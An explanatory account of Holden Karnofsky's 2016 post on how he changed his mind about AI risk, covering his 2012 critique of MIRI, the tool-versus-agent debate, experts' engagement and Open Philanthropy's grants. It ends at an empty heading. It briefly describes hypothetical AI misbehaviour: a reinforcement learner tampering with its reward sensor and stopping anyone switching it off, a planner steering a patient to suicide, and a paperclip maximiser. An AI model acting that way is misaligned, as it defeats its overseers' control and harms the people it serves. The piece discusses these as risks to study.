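# Holden Karnofsky's 2016 Account of Changing His Mind about AI Risk

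## What Karnofsky believed from 2007 to 2012

*Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* is a blog post that Holden Karnofsky published on 6 September 2016, when he ran the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaking organisation. It summarises a longer personal document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (from here on, the full write-up). In both, Karnofsky explained how he had come to take three things more seriously: the risks of advanced AI, the community that had been telling him about those risks, and ideas that nobody can test quickly. The post drew interest because Karnofsky had argued publicly and at length in 2012 against giving money to the leading AI-risk charity. By 2016 he advocated work on AI risk, and he named his change of view as a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to fund it.

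Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell in 2007 to find charities that were proven, cost-effective and able to grow. In 2011 they announced GiveWell Labs, which would consider any giving opportunity. It grew into Open Philanthropy, which was funded mostly by the foundation Good Ventures and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The charity in the 2012 dispute was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), known until 2013 as the Singularity Institute. Its best-known thinker, Eliezer Yudkowsky, worked on what is now called the value alignment problem, which is how to give a powerful AI system objectives that match what people want.

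Karnofsky met MIRI's supporters in 2007, among readers of the blogs Overcoming Bias and, later, Less Wrong. The term "effective altruism", for the attempt to use reasoning and evidence to do as much good as possible, only became prominent in 2013, so his full write-up used the term "pre-effective-altruists". Here, "the effective altruism community" means this circle and excludes the donors he knew through GiveWell's recommended charities.

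### Three starting positions

Karnofsky never thought AI risk was a silly subject. He writes in the full write-up that in 2007 he accepted that extremely powerful AI was possible in principle, that it could be among the most important developments in history, and that nothing guaranteed it would share human aims. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit*, from June 2010, he called it a shame that so many people laughed off the discussion. According to his notes from a February 2011 interview with MIRI's staff, he told them he agreed with many of their most controversial views.

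Karnofsky held back because he knew little about AI research, and hardly any of the people who knew more endorsed MIRI. He reasoned that the more important a topic is, the more likely it is that some community of credentialed experts covers it. MIRI's staff did not look like those experts, so he concluded that the real ones must be somewhere else. The simplest explanation for their silence, he thought, was that they had strong counterarguments and were not bothering to engage. His reasoning depended heavily on this explanation, but experts would be just as silent if none of them had ever looked into the question.

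He had a lower opinion of the community than of its subject. Its members had no accomplishments that impressed him, and some of his dealings with them suggested that they were hard to work with and worse than most at running organisations. Yet their ambitions were enormous. MIRI's staff seemed to consider it a real possibility that they would build a general AI themselves, well ahead of anyone else.

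Karnofsky also found the arguments thin. His example was "Astronomical Waste", an essay of about five pages in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian should simply minimise existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. When Karnofsky tried arguments like this on friends, they usually thought the arguments "seem crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly". In the comments under the 2010 post, he also objected that the case for existential-risk charities would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, the proposals or the staff.

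Some of his contacts thought he was resisting their ideas only because they sounded absurd. He granted that this might be a factor, even a major one. But he also suspected that he was giving their arguments extra credit because they talked in a style he liked and shared, with explicit reasoning and indifference to politeness.

Both judgements rested on Karnofsky's view of where good ideas come from. He thought any one person's reasoning was extremely unreliable, and he trusted feedback loops, in which people try something, look at the result, adjust it a little and repeat the process many times. He knew that a few projects have enormously outsized effects, but he believed that these also came from feedback loops. He therefore thought a donor would learn little from a forecast of lives saved, and more from asking how many chances a project's staff would have to come across something they had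 not foreseen. He had high hopes for GiveWell because it might give nonprofits the feedback they lacked. AI risk looked to him like a particularly bad case because its advocates relied on reasoning alone, with no prospect of testing it and little contact with outside experts.

### Pascal's mugging

Many of MIRI's supporters responded to these doubts by telling Karnofsky that the stakes were enormous, so MIRI would be the best place to give even if it had almost no chance of succeeding. He called this argument Pascal's mugging, a term that came from MIRI's own circle. In the thought experiment, a stranger demands money and claims, without evidence, that an astronomical number of lives depends on it. However low a probability the victim assigns to the claim, the stranger can name a number of lives large enough to make paying seem like the better choice.

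Karnofsky was willing to act on small probabilities when he was confident in them. He wrote in 2010 that if a billion people faced a one-in-a-billion risk of dying early, and he had high confidence in those numbers, he would pay to remove the risk. He considered a case a mugging when he had no sense of the probability except that it seemed very low. In such cases, he thought, people cannot come up with a figure small enough to justify refusing the offer, yet accepting would be foolish. Nick Beckstead, who later worked for Open Philanthropy, objected that a person can be unsure of a probability and still be confident that it exceeds some floor. For example, nobody knows how the copper market will do in thirty years, but Beckstead put the odds of its doing really well at no less than one in a thousand. Karnofsky replied that he could not comfortably name any floor for MIRI's chance of success.

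In August 2011 he gave the intuition a mathematical form in GiveWell's *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)*. An estimate of how much good a donation does is a noisy measurement. A sensible donor combines it with a prior, which is what one would expect of such a donation before seeing the estimate. If the prior and the error both follow bell curves, the combined figure is

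$$\frac{e\,m + p\,x}{e + p}$$

where *m* is the prior's average, *p* its variance, *x* the new estimate and *e* the variance of the estimate's error. Say that *m* and *p* are both 1 and somebody estimates the benefit at 1,000. If *e* is also 1, the combined figure is about 500. If *e* is a million, it barely exceeds 1. The contrast in *error adjusted expected value* (2011), a response on a philosophy blog, is between the chance of a large asteroid strike, which counts for nearly its full weight, and a rough guess that some frightening future technology will destroy the world, which should hardly move anyone.

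The method depends heavily on the prior. A prior shaped like a bell curve with a small variance all but rules out a donation a thousand times better than average before anyone has looked at the evidence. A donor who thinks such donations exist will choose a different curve. The worry about shaky estimates also applied outside AI. Later the same year, Karnofsky's organisation, GiveWell, reported in *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* that one of the most prominent sources of such estimates for foreign aid had major problems.

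MIRI's staff also rejected the tiny-chance argument, as they had told Karnofsky in the February 2011 interview. His objection therefore applied to some of MIRI's donors but not to MIRI's own case, which was that the probability was not tiny. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and major donor, put the probability of dying in an AI disaster in double digits when he and Karnofsky compared their views by phone and email (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

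### The May 2012 critique

Once GiveWell Labs was open to any kind of charity, Karnofsky felt he owed his readers an explanation for not recommending MIRI. He posted it on Less Wrong, where MIRI's supporters would see it, as *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Dario Amodei, who had joined the phone call with Tallinn and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was one of the people who commented on the draft.

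Karnofsky began by restating MIRI's case. Somebody may build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way, within 20 to 100 years. It will probably act to maximise a utility function, which is a score over possible states of the world, and humans will be unable to stop it. Human values are a tiny subset of the possible goals, so the utility function will be disastrously wrong unless the AGI's designers take great care. People therefore need a theory of "Friendliness" before anyone builds an AGI.

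Karnofsky's first objection assumed that MIRI had built its AGI, had an apparently airtight argument that the goals were Friendly, and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people check the argument before switching the machine on. He still put the probability at over 90% that the outcome would be as bad as one from an unfriendly machine. The designers might fail to capture the values they had in mind, or they might capture them perfectly and discover that those values lead to catastrophe. The machine might also have good goals but a flawed picture of the world, and the flaw might go unnoticed until the machine had already changed a great deal. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where mistakes in security proofs still turn up after decades of research. He wrote that going ahead without experiments would be "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory".

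He admitted he had no rigorous argument for the 90% figure. It reflects his distrust of plans without feedback loops, and it gives little reason to worry less about AI.

He also thought there was a more than 90% chance that MIRI's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up looking nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. MIRI's scenario seemed to need a sudden jump to general intelligence, whereas Karnofsky saw specialised programs overtaking people in one domain after another. He expected these programs to change the world, or the study of AI itself, so much that any earlier theory would be useless. He had told Tallinn that the work was a bit like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use. Programmers also didn't seem to separate intelligence from good behaviour in practice. As far as he could tell, the only way to judge the intelligence of Siri, Apple's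 assistant, was to see how helpful it was.

Much of the post bluntly criticised MIRI as an organisation. Karnofsky wrote that MIRI had published a huge amount of argument but had not clearly answered his basic objections. Two famous supporters, the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, had not endorsed MIRI's specific claims on the record, and their talks made him suspect that they disagreed with those claims. The staff had set themselves no demanding tests. In 2011 he had suggested that they sell something harmless, such as speech recognition or translation software, and they had answered that knowledge useful for building AGI could be dangerous to spread. They appeared to believe that they were unusually rational, on the evidence of essays about rationality. Karnofsky compared this to judging a basketball player by a series of enjoyable essays on basketball. They spent much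 of their time on blog posts and rationality training instead of AI theory. In 2009 MIRI had also lost $118,803 to theft, when its budget for the year was $541,080.

### Tool and agent

The objection that Karnofsky developed at most length concerned the kind of machine MIRI had in mind. His model of an alternative was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each one on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and look again. The program does not drive the car, and it has no reason to trick anybody. Karnofsky called software like this a tool, and he called software that acts on its own conclusions an agent. He set out the difference as two sets of instructions:

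- **Tool:** (1) Calculate which action A would maximise parameter P, given the data set D. (2) Summarise the calculation for the user: what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions score well.
- **Agent:** (1) Calculate which action A would maximise parameter P, given the data set D. (2) Carry out A.

Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate calculating an action from carrying it out in nearly all existing software, and probably in AGI too, so they could leave out the second step. In 2011 he had sketched such a program for Tallinn in a few lines of code. It turns the user's request into a scoring rule, predicts the outcome of every possible action from a fixed body of data, and reports the action with the highest score. Only the prediction step would have to exceed what people and computers could already do. He distinguished this kind of tool, which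 he believed had no goals that people needed to contain, from an "oracle", a machine with goals of its own that people lock in a box and question.

Karnofsky told Tallinn that a tool would be enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted, including control of the world. Tallinn worried that a tool could easily be turned into an agent. For example, somebody could write a trivial program that keeps asking the tool which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends it. Tallinn understood Karnofsky to be nearly certain, at 99% or more, that the first AGI would be a tool, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to make another kind of AGI. Tallinn gave that combination less than 10%, and probably less than 1%. Karnofsky said that this was not exactly his position but might be close enough for their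 purposes.

By 2012, Karnofsky had an answer to the worry about a race for power. He argued that a programmer who unleashes an agent to get ahead of rivals is ignoring ordinary caution and would ignore Friendliness theory too, so the remedy is security. That may be right about reckless people, but it doesn't address careful people who want an agent because it is more useful and would welcome a theory that made it safer.

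Since MIRI encouraged work on agents and had published almost nothing on tools, Karnofsky concluded that its research would probably have no effect, and that any effect would make human extinction more likely. He still thought existential risk was a fairly promising cause, and he advised donors who cared about it to set money aside in a fund for other organisations in the future.

### The replies

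Yudkowsky answered the tool argument in June 2012. He argued that a system that only reports plans needs much the same safety work as one that carries them out. Both need a predictive model of the world, and someone has to get either program to identify the user in that model and infer what the user wants. He thought the specialists MIRI hoped to recruit were right for both jobs.

He also thought that "report the plan" was a much harder instruction to carry out than it sounds. No program can go through every possible action. Researchers needed about thirty years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube take 20 moves and to find a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer, even though every move of a cube has a known result. A planner for the real world would have to use shortcuts in its search, so its answer would depend on those shortcuts as well as on the goal. The plan would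 also need an explanation, and the only one available for a pawn move by the chess computer Deep Blue was a tree of billions of move sequences.

Suppose the designers reward the program for leaving the user with accurate beliefs. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program reports that death is imminent and unavoidable. The patient then commits suicide, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

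Finally, Yudkowsky denied that MIRI had overlooked something obvious. The AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not settled on tools as the solution, and the leading textbook discussed AI risk for three and a half pages without mentioning them. Plenty of ordinary software also acts without making suggestions first, such as the software that adjusts a car's fuel mixture. Yudkowsky meant this as a defence of MIRI, but it also weakened Karnofsky's best guess that experts ignored MIRI because of the difference between tools and agents. If that guess were right, some of those experts should have mentioned this difference. Their failure to do so was later one of Karnofsky's reasons for dropping the argument.

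Karnofsky had come close to claiming that building a tool rather than an agent would make MIRI's kind of research unnecessary. These arguments show that it would not, though they don't show that a tool is as dangerous as an agent, and Yudkowsky left open that a planner of this kind might turn out to be the best design. Karnofsky was not persuaded at the time. He answered that good interfaces already let people understand very complicated software, and he asked for examples of existing programs where that approach had failed.

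MIRI conceded much of Karnofsky's criticism of it as an organisation. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. Karnofsky counted this admission as a significant mark in MIRI's favour. In the comments on the post, Muehlhauser listed what MIRI had lacked before September 2011, the month he joined the staff: a strategic plan, a working donor database, staff worklogs, and enough monitoring of its funds to notice a theft. When another commenter suggested that the improvements had needed more money, Muehlhauser disagreed, writing that many of them came straight out of *Nonprofits for Dummies* and that what had been missing was general rationality.

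### What he said could change his mind

Karnofsky described his views as very open to revision and said what could change them. He would read up to 50,000 words of reply, provided that MIRI's executive director or a majority of its board authorised the text for publication. This condition meant he didn't have to read through all the comments, and it gave MIRI a reason to pick its best material. More impressive achievements or better endorsements would also count. For example, clear public statements from Thiel and Kurzweil in support of MIRI's specific arguments would shift his views somewhat. If new arguments convinced him that MIRI was an outstanding opportunity, he expected to try to raise money for it.

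Muehlhauser authorised three texts: his own *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), the list of improvements, and Yudkowsky's essay on tools. Together they came to 13,940 words, little more than a quarter of the allowance. Karnofsky thanked Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky but kept his position. In their email exchange the year before, he had given Tallinn a shorter version of his terms, saying he would change his mind if somebody persuaded him on the substance, or if he saw "a broad enough consensus of people who ought to know better than I".

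## What changed his mind between 2013 and 2016

Karnofsky's 2012 case against MIRI relied on a guess that AI experts ignored MIRI because they had strong counterarguments. By early 2015 he believed that most of them had never engaged with the question. In the full write-up he calls this the most important change in his thinking about AI risk and says it began in 2013, when he moved to San Francisco.

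### What AI researchers told him

In San Francisco, Karnofsky met more people who worked on AI and machine learning. They described colleagues who had little interest in MIRI's topics, or who avoided those topics for fear of seeming unserious, and who did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks. Tallinn had made a similar point in his 2011 exchange with Karnofsky, saying that AI developers "aren't necessarily aware of these issues". But Tallinn was a major MIRI donor, and the new reports came from people who worked in the field.

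Karnofsky also talked a lot with Amodei and with Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford. Both thought MIRI had a bad strategy, and in October 2013 he brought them to a meeting with its staff. According to the transcript MIRI (2014) published, Steinhardt doubted that designers had to build safety in from the ground up and that mathematicians were the best recruits. Amodei doubted that an AI would necessarily be dangerous just because nobody could fully understand some of its parts, such as a neural network for vision. These objections were to MIRI's approach and don't settle whether the problem is real.

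In January 2014 Karnofsky's team began what it called a "shallow investigation" of AI risk, meaning a brief look at a possible cause. The team published notes from interviews with three senior computer scientists.

Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, was the least worried. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014), he said advanced AI was probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years. Computer viruses worried him more, because criminals gain from writing better ones, while researchers have few incentives to build an AI that threatens society. In the very long run, he could imagine an accident with a program that had become too sophisticated to understand. He knew of little focused discussion of such questions and thought researchers should give them at least a little attention.

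Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the leading AI textbook, was worried about AI risk, and his explanations for his colleagues' silence did not imply that the risk was small. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he said that the subject reminded people of science fiction, that researchers sometimes heard warnings as technophobic attacks on their field, and that working on distant risks took time away from current projects. There was also no technical framework for studying the question rigorously.

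Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University saw no evidence that machines were likely to improve themselves in a runaway chain reaction, partly because learning systems run out of memory. CALO, an assistant program he had worked on, filled its disks in about a week. But he also said in GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014) that AI researchers might not be well suited to judging AI safety. He compared them to the developers of jet propulsion, who may not have been the right people to ask whether it would lead to speed records or bombers.

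So two of the three did have brief counterarguments, mostly about timing, incentives and the machines of the time. Alexander Berger, the GiveWell analyst who conducted the interviews, published his conclusions in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* in June 2014. He was inclined to defer to the majority of experts, but he had not seen credible AI researchers publish a rigorous assessment supporting their lack of concern. He ranked AI behind biosecurity and geoengineering.

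Karnofsky added a note to Berger's post saying that he found the cause substantially more promising. He wanted to know whether the lack of activity came from "justified confidence that action is not needed now" or from people failing to act despite a reasonable chance that acting would help. He guessed that people were failing to act.

### The reception of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, about the dangers of AI far more capable than humans, came out later in 2014. In one simplified scenario, an AI that manages a factory has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, so it converts the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. The AI is pursuing exactly the goal its designers gave it.

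Karnofsky had skimmed the book before its release and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore it or pan it. Instead it received much praise, some of it from public figures, and Russell agreed that there was a value alignment problem. Karnofsky's friends in machine learning also gave him the impression that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. This was directly relevant to his question, because if the points were new to those researchers, they could not already have refuted them.

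The critics included the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, whose *The Myth of AI* (2014) was discussed on the website Edge.org. Lanier asks readers to imagine cheap 3-D-printed drones that kill people. He argues that it hardly matters whether terrorists or an AI sends them out, so society should find ways to control the drones and stop worrying about the algorithm. This approach works if people know in advance which device is dangerous, but Bostrom was worried about a system that could find its own means, such as influencing people or exploiting existing infrastructure.

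Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the write-up of the shallow investigation, describes the Edge discussion as broadly representative of the arguments against concern, and "largely unconvincing". Many critics had argued against the idea of conscious machines with negative emotions and had not addressed a machine that faithfully pursues a badly specified objective. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) suggested that some participants probably hadn't had time to read the book. If so, the discussion is good evidence that experts had not engaged with the case for concern, but weak evidence of what they would have said if they had.

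Karnofsky also noticed that no AI researcher was using anything like his distinction between tools and agents. Russell came close in his interview when he said a program that only checks whether statements are true would be less dangerous than one that makes decisions, but he did not treat this as a reason to stop worrying.

### The inference in numbers

Karnofsky did not put probabilities on any of this, so the numbers below are invented to illustrate the reasoning. Suppose someone in 2012 thinks experts are four times as likely to have strong counterarguments as not to have engaged with the arguments. Under Bayes's rule, each new observation multiplies these odds by its probability if experts have counterarguments, divided by its probability if they have not engaged.

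| Observation | Probability if experts have counterarguments | Probability if experts have not engaged | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 4 to 1 |
| Experts are silent about MIRI | 0.9 | 0.8 | 4.5 to 1 |
| Many receive Bostrom's book well | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.75 to 1 |

Experts' silence barely changes the odds that strong counterarguments exist, because experts would probably be silent either way. So someone who felt sure in 2012 that counterarguments existed was relying almost entirely on their starting odds. Karnofsky's came from his belief that important topics attract qualified experts. The book's reception matters much more, lowering the probability of strong counterarguments from about 82% to about 43%.

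Karnofsky changed his mind more gradually than this. His note of June 2014 shows that he already leaned towards "not engaged" before the book came out, so his conversations with researchers must have contributed. The calculation also removes only a reason for dismissing Bostrom's arguments. It doesn't directly measure how dangerous AI is, so those arguments still have to be judged on their merits.

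### The Puerto Rico conference

Karnofsky's team paused its investigation when it learned that the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit, was planning a conference on the subject. The conference ran from 2 to 5 January 2015 in San Juan. Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, Google's director of research, and Russell as members of the organising committee. One session covered how and when people would create human-level AI, and another covered whether an "intelligence explosion" was science or fiction. The organisers kept the media out and barred anyone from sharing a participant's statements without permission. Howie Lempel and Steinhardt attended for Open Philanthropy, so Karnofsky learned about the conference from reports.

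An open letter followed, calling for research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial". In an early 2015 update, Open Philanthropy took the letter as a fairly clear sign that a wide variety of qualified people saw real risks and useful work to do. Karnofsky is more careful in his later account, writing that the letter was too broad to be a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. But he adds that everything he knew, including the reports from the conference, had falsified his guess that strong hidden counterarguments existed.

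Coefficient Giving also considered how to interpret the signatures. If the signatories wanted more research on losing control of AI, that was a reason to take the problem seriously. If they had signed without meaning to support such research, they had not engaged with the question, which was also a reason for concern. This reasoning is consistent, even though both interpretations support concern, as long as another outcome, such as prominent researchers refusing to sign and explaining why, would have counted against the risk.

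The conference was not independent of the earlier evidence. Tallinn helped pay for it, and he, Bostrom and Yudkowsky were all on the programme. So was Elon Musk, whose public warnings about AI seemed to draw on Bostrom's book and who then committed $10 million to research. To continue with invented numbers, suppose the probability of a friendly conference is 0.3 if experts have counterarguments and 0.6 if they have not engaged. Treated as independent evidence, the conference would halve the odds that experts have counterarguments, from 0.75 to about 0.38 to 1. But some of the same people had already received the book well, which made a friendly conference likely in either case. If the probabilities are instead 0.7 and 0.8, the odds only fall to about 0.66 to 1. The best reason to give the conference more weight is that Mitchell and Dietterich also took part and could have presented a strong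 counterargument if they had one.

### Tools, MIRI and the missing experts

Meanwhile, progress in AI was undermining the tool idea itself. In deep learning, a program adjusts a large network of numbers until it performs well on examples. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns which ones bring a reward. Karnofsky came to think that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. A system trained this way learns what to do without necessarily producing a list of options and their likely consequences for a person to read. His Google Maps model also depended on people being able to see why a program does what it does, which both methods seemed to make extremely hard.

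He had known this was possible but thought it unlikely. In 2011 he told Tallinn that most useful superhuman programs were closer to "written by humans" than to programs that had taught themselves. He thought that trial and error could work for chess, where programmers know all the rules, but that a general intelligence would need a perfect simulation of the real world to learn in. By 2016 he still saw some potential in tools, but a greater risk that they would prove infeasible.

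His opinion of MIRI also improved, especially regarding its earlier lack of focus. Muehlhauser told him at the October 2013 meeting that MIRI had turned to technical research at the start of that year, and that other groups had taken over the rationality training and community building. MIRI's next director, Nate Soares, writing as So8res on the Effective Altruism Forum, agreed that the old institute had made "some obvious mistakes" and pointed to Karnofsky's critique. Better management made MIRI a more plausible candidate for funding, though it has little bearing on how dangerous AI is.

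Karnofsky concluded that no academic or other field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI. The risks mix technical and social questions, don't correspond to any recognisable near-term problem, and belong to no particular branch of computer science. He could not name anyone who clearly qualified as an expert, or anyone who had clearly thought harder about the issues than Bostrom and the relevant staff at MIRI. He had previously thought that the real experts were somewhere else, but he now thought there weren't any.

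### Why he came to trust the network

This also changed his opinion of the people who had told him about AI risk. He had considered their concern a strange obsession of the effective altruism community, but now saw it as a real early insight. However, he warned that the importance of the cause was far from settled.

Between 2013 and 2015, Open Philanthropy looked for causes that were important, neglected and tractable. Karnofsky found that most of the causes that excited the community, including farm animal welfare and biosecurity, were outstanding by these criteria. He concluded that the community's enthusiasm was a better guide than he had thought to which causes he would favour after investigating them. But Open Philanthropy did not select its causes independently of the community. Berger had reported in 2014 that most of the people he could find who thought broadly about catastrophic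 risks had connections to the community, so its members had some influence on the selections.

Through closer contact, Karnofsky also learned that he had misjudged how these people reasoned. MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) records a meeting that January at which Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, like MIRI's staff in 2011, did not defend Pascal's mugging, the argument that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit is enough to justify acting. Karnofsky complained that people used "Astronomical Waste" to prove that existential risk should come first, although the essay does not address whether the risk is neglected. Yudkowsky agreed and offered to issue a joint statement. Karnofsky came away thinking that key staff at MIRI and at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute did not rely on Pascal's mugging, and generally expected to argue for probabilities of at least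 1% or 10%.

Karnofsky had also thought that the community's arguments were thin. Carl Shulman, a researcher he had known since his early encounters with the group, helped change his mind about this. Karnofsky found Shulman broadly knowledgeable and as critical of the literature as GiveWell tried to be. GiveWell (2013) interviewed Shulman about catastrophic risks and the moral importance of future generations.

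The community was also growing. Two of its organisations, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, went full-time in 2012. Several of the community's organisations had lasted longer and seemed better run than Karnofsky had expected, and their work brought donors and strong job candidates to GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. He called this a moderate update, because it was too early to judge most of what they were trying to do.

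Karnofsky had once planned to become more like people with impressive conventional achievements, which implied that further study would move his views towards theirs, but his views moved further away. Such people often seemed to him too busy to think carefully about questions outside their own work. A successful machine learning researcher, for example, might never have had the time or inclination to reflect on long-term risks.

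In his 2016 post, Karnofsky calls the community the closest thing Open Philanthropy has to a natural "peer group", because the two share a basic goal. He still objected to many of its ideas and to some of its people and organisations. He also considered whether he had changed his mind simply because his social circle had changed, and thought this was a real but relatively minor factor. He shared a house with Beckstead, who was well connected in the community. His other housemates were sympathetic to effective altruism but not closely involved, and most of his contact with the community's members was professional.

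### History without feedback loops

Karnofsky found his third change of mind, about where good ideas come from, the hardest to trace. One of the first projects at GiveWell Labs was to study the history of philanthropy, starting with a scan of 100 claimed successes. He was surprised by how many were impressive and how many had worked out roughly as planned without much feedback along the way. He doubted that survivorship bias, in which people remember the attempts that happened to succeed by chance, was the whole explanation, because so many of the successes came from a very few large foundations.

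He read more widely about scientific and economic progress, mostly in his own time. Bell Labs, Xerox PARC and DARPA, the US military's research agency, had faced little competition or accountability but had produced great value through risky, long-term investments. He also believed that deliberate government policy had been important in helping many countries industrialise.

Karnofsky was just as surprised by individual thinkers. Jeremy Bentham, a founder of utilitarianism, used simple logic to reach moral conclusions that many people found repugnant. Karnofsky would have expected many of these to look badly misguided today, but he came across no obvious embarrassments, and he found that Bentham had supported the abolition of slavery, equal rights for women and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts. He saw a similar pattern among other Enlightenment thinkers and among scientists who had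 reasoned well from sparse facts, sometimes in several fields. He also looked for famous scientists who had been badly wrong outside their own subjects and found some, but fewer than he expected.

Karnofsky admits that he kept no good records of this informal reading. Survivorship bias is also hard to rule out, since later generations are more likely to celebrate thinkers whose views they came to share. But he had started from the position that feedback loops were necessary for doing good, and a moderate number of real exceptions is enough to refute that. As late as January 2014, he told MIRI that the track record of "visualizing where it's all going is really bad". By 2016 he thought that past futurists, though far from mostly correct, had been accurate enough to make long-term forecasting worth attempting.

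GiveWell's work pushed him in the same direction. Measuring charities' results proved much harder than he had expected. On his old view, this meant the charities were probably even less effective than he had feared. But when he visited projects, he saw fewer problems than he had expected.

All this made him more interested in simple arguments that have surprising implications and no clear flaws, but make many people instinctively uncomfortable. Besides AI risk and Bentham's views, his examples were the cases for changing immigration policy and land use rules. He used to distrust such arguments, but now thought they deserved serious attention until somebody found a flaw, because they often turned out to be real innovations.

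He kept much of his old view. He still thought that feedback loops were very powerful, that donors should be more careful without them, and that even the effective altruists who impressed him most underweighted them. He saw a strong case for GiveWell's top charities, especially for people with little time to investigate anything else, and he rejected the claim that giving to them "can't be rational if you care about future generations".

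### New rules for unusual ideas

Karnofsky wanted to recognise the next promising cause faster, so he drew some rules from the experience. He would be less inclined to treat a lack of expert endorsements as evidence against an argument. He would give more weight to arguments that got significant attention from the relevant people in the effective altruism community. On a topic without obvious experts, he would look for somebody who shared his values and had thought about the topic longer and harder than he had, and he expected to find such people mostly in that community.

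He would also spend more time investigating ideas that sound important but "wacky", and he would need less proof to conclude that the reason an idea lacked support was that nobody had engaged with it. But he remained unwilling to bet on an idea he had not investigated thoroughly, however logical it seemed.

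## The grants that followed, 2015 to 2026

Open Philanthropy was funding work on AI risk by August 2015, a year before Karnofsky publicly explained his change of mind. After the Puerto Rico conference, the Future of Life Institute invited researchers to apply for about $6 million of Musk's $10 million, and nearly 300 did. Lempel read the first-round applications with Amodei's help and concluded that the money would not cover all the good proposals, so Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. It wrote in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) that this was enough to fund every proposal the review panel rated among the strongest.

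The 37 winning projects included one from MIRI, on keeping the interests of superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Dietterich led another, on building systems that detect when they are in an unfamiliar situation, although he had told GiveWell he saw no evidence for runaway self-improvement.

Open Philanthropy had some complaints about the process. Based on the institute's figures, it had expected more very strong proposals than it found. Finalists had also heard that requests under $100,000 had a better chance, which may have discouraged some leading institutions. Deep learning was under-represented, which mattered more once Karnofsky began planning for powerful AI within 20 years.

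### The decision of May 2016

In May 2016 Karnofsky announced that AI risk would be a major priority for the year. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he defined transformative AI as AI that causes a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could qualify without having every human ability, for example by greatly speeding up science. He gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%.

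Years earlier, Karnofsky had told Beckstead that he couldn't put a lower bound on MIRI's chance of success. Now he gave two lower bounds, but for the chance of transformative AI, which could arrive without any charity being able to make it safer. Still, a 10% chance of transformative AI is far too large for the argument to count as Pascal's mugging.

He admitted that the evidence for the estimate was hard to share. In the expert survey he found most useful, researchers gave the year by which they saw a 10% chance of AI that could do most human jobs. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, but he suspected that people had answered without much thought. He relied more on long technical discussions with Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah, another machine learning researcher. All three were close friends of his, and he warned that they were early in their careers and not a representative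 sample. Readers couldn't check these conversations, and he didn't expect the post to convince them.

In a second post, still on the Coefficient Giving website, Karnofsky judged the cause by importance, neglectedness and tractability. On importance, he worried that authoritarians or terrorists would misuse transformative AI, and that a capable system might cause a disaster by pursuing a badly specified goal. His rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, because people would take precautions. But he thought the stakes were high enough to make the cause important anyway, even though transformative AI might be decades away. On neglectedness, he thought few people in the large field of AI studied these risks. The one comparably large private funder he knew of, Musk, had shifted his focus to OpenAI, a new AI lab.

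Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. In 2012 he had expected AI to change so much that any early safety theory would be useless. That objection is weaker if transformative AI arrives within 20 years, because the methods of 2016 might still be in use. Researchers had also described problems to him that seemed worth working on however soon transformative AI arrived. For example, a reinforcement learning system might learn to play Atari games by maximising the score it receives as a reward. A much more capable system outside a game might meet the formal definition of its task by tampering with the sensor that reports its reward so that it always reads the maximum, and then stopping anyone from switching the system off or undoing the change.

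Karnofsky called the decision an example of hits-based giving, which means funding many risky projects and expecting a few large successes to justify the rest. At first he was risking senior staff time more than money, because he wasn't sure he would find large grants to make that year. Without the 20-year estimate, he would probably have kept AI as a focus area but given it a lower priority.

### MIRI's grants

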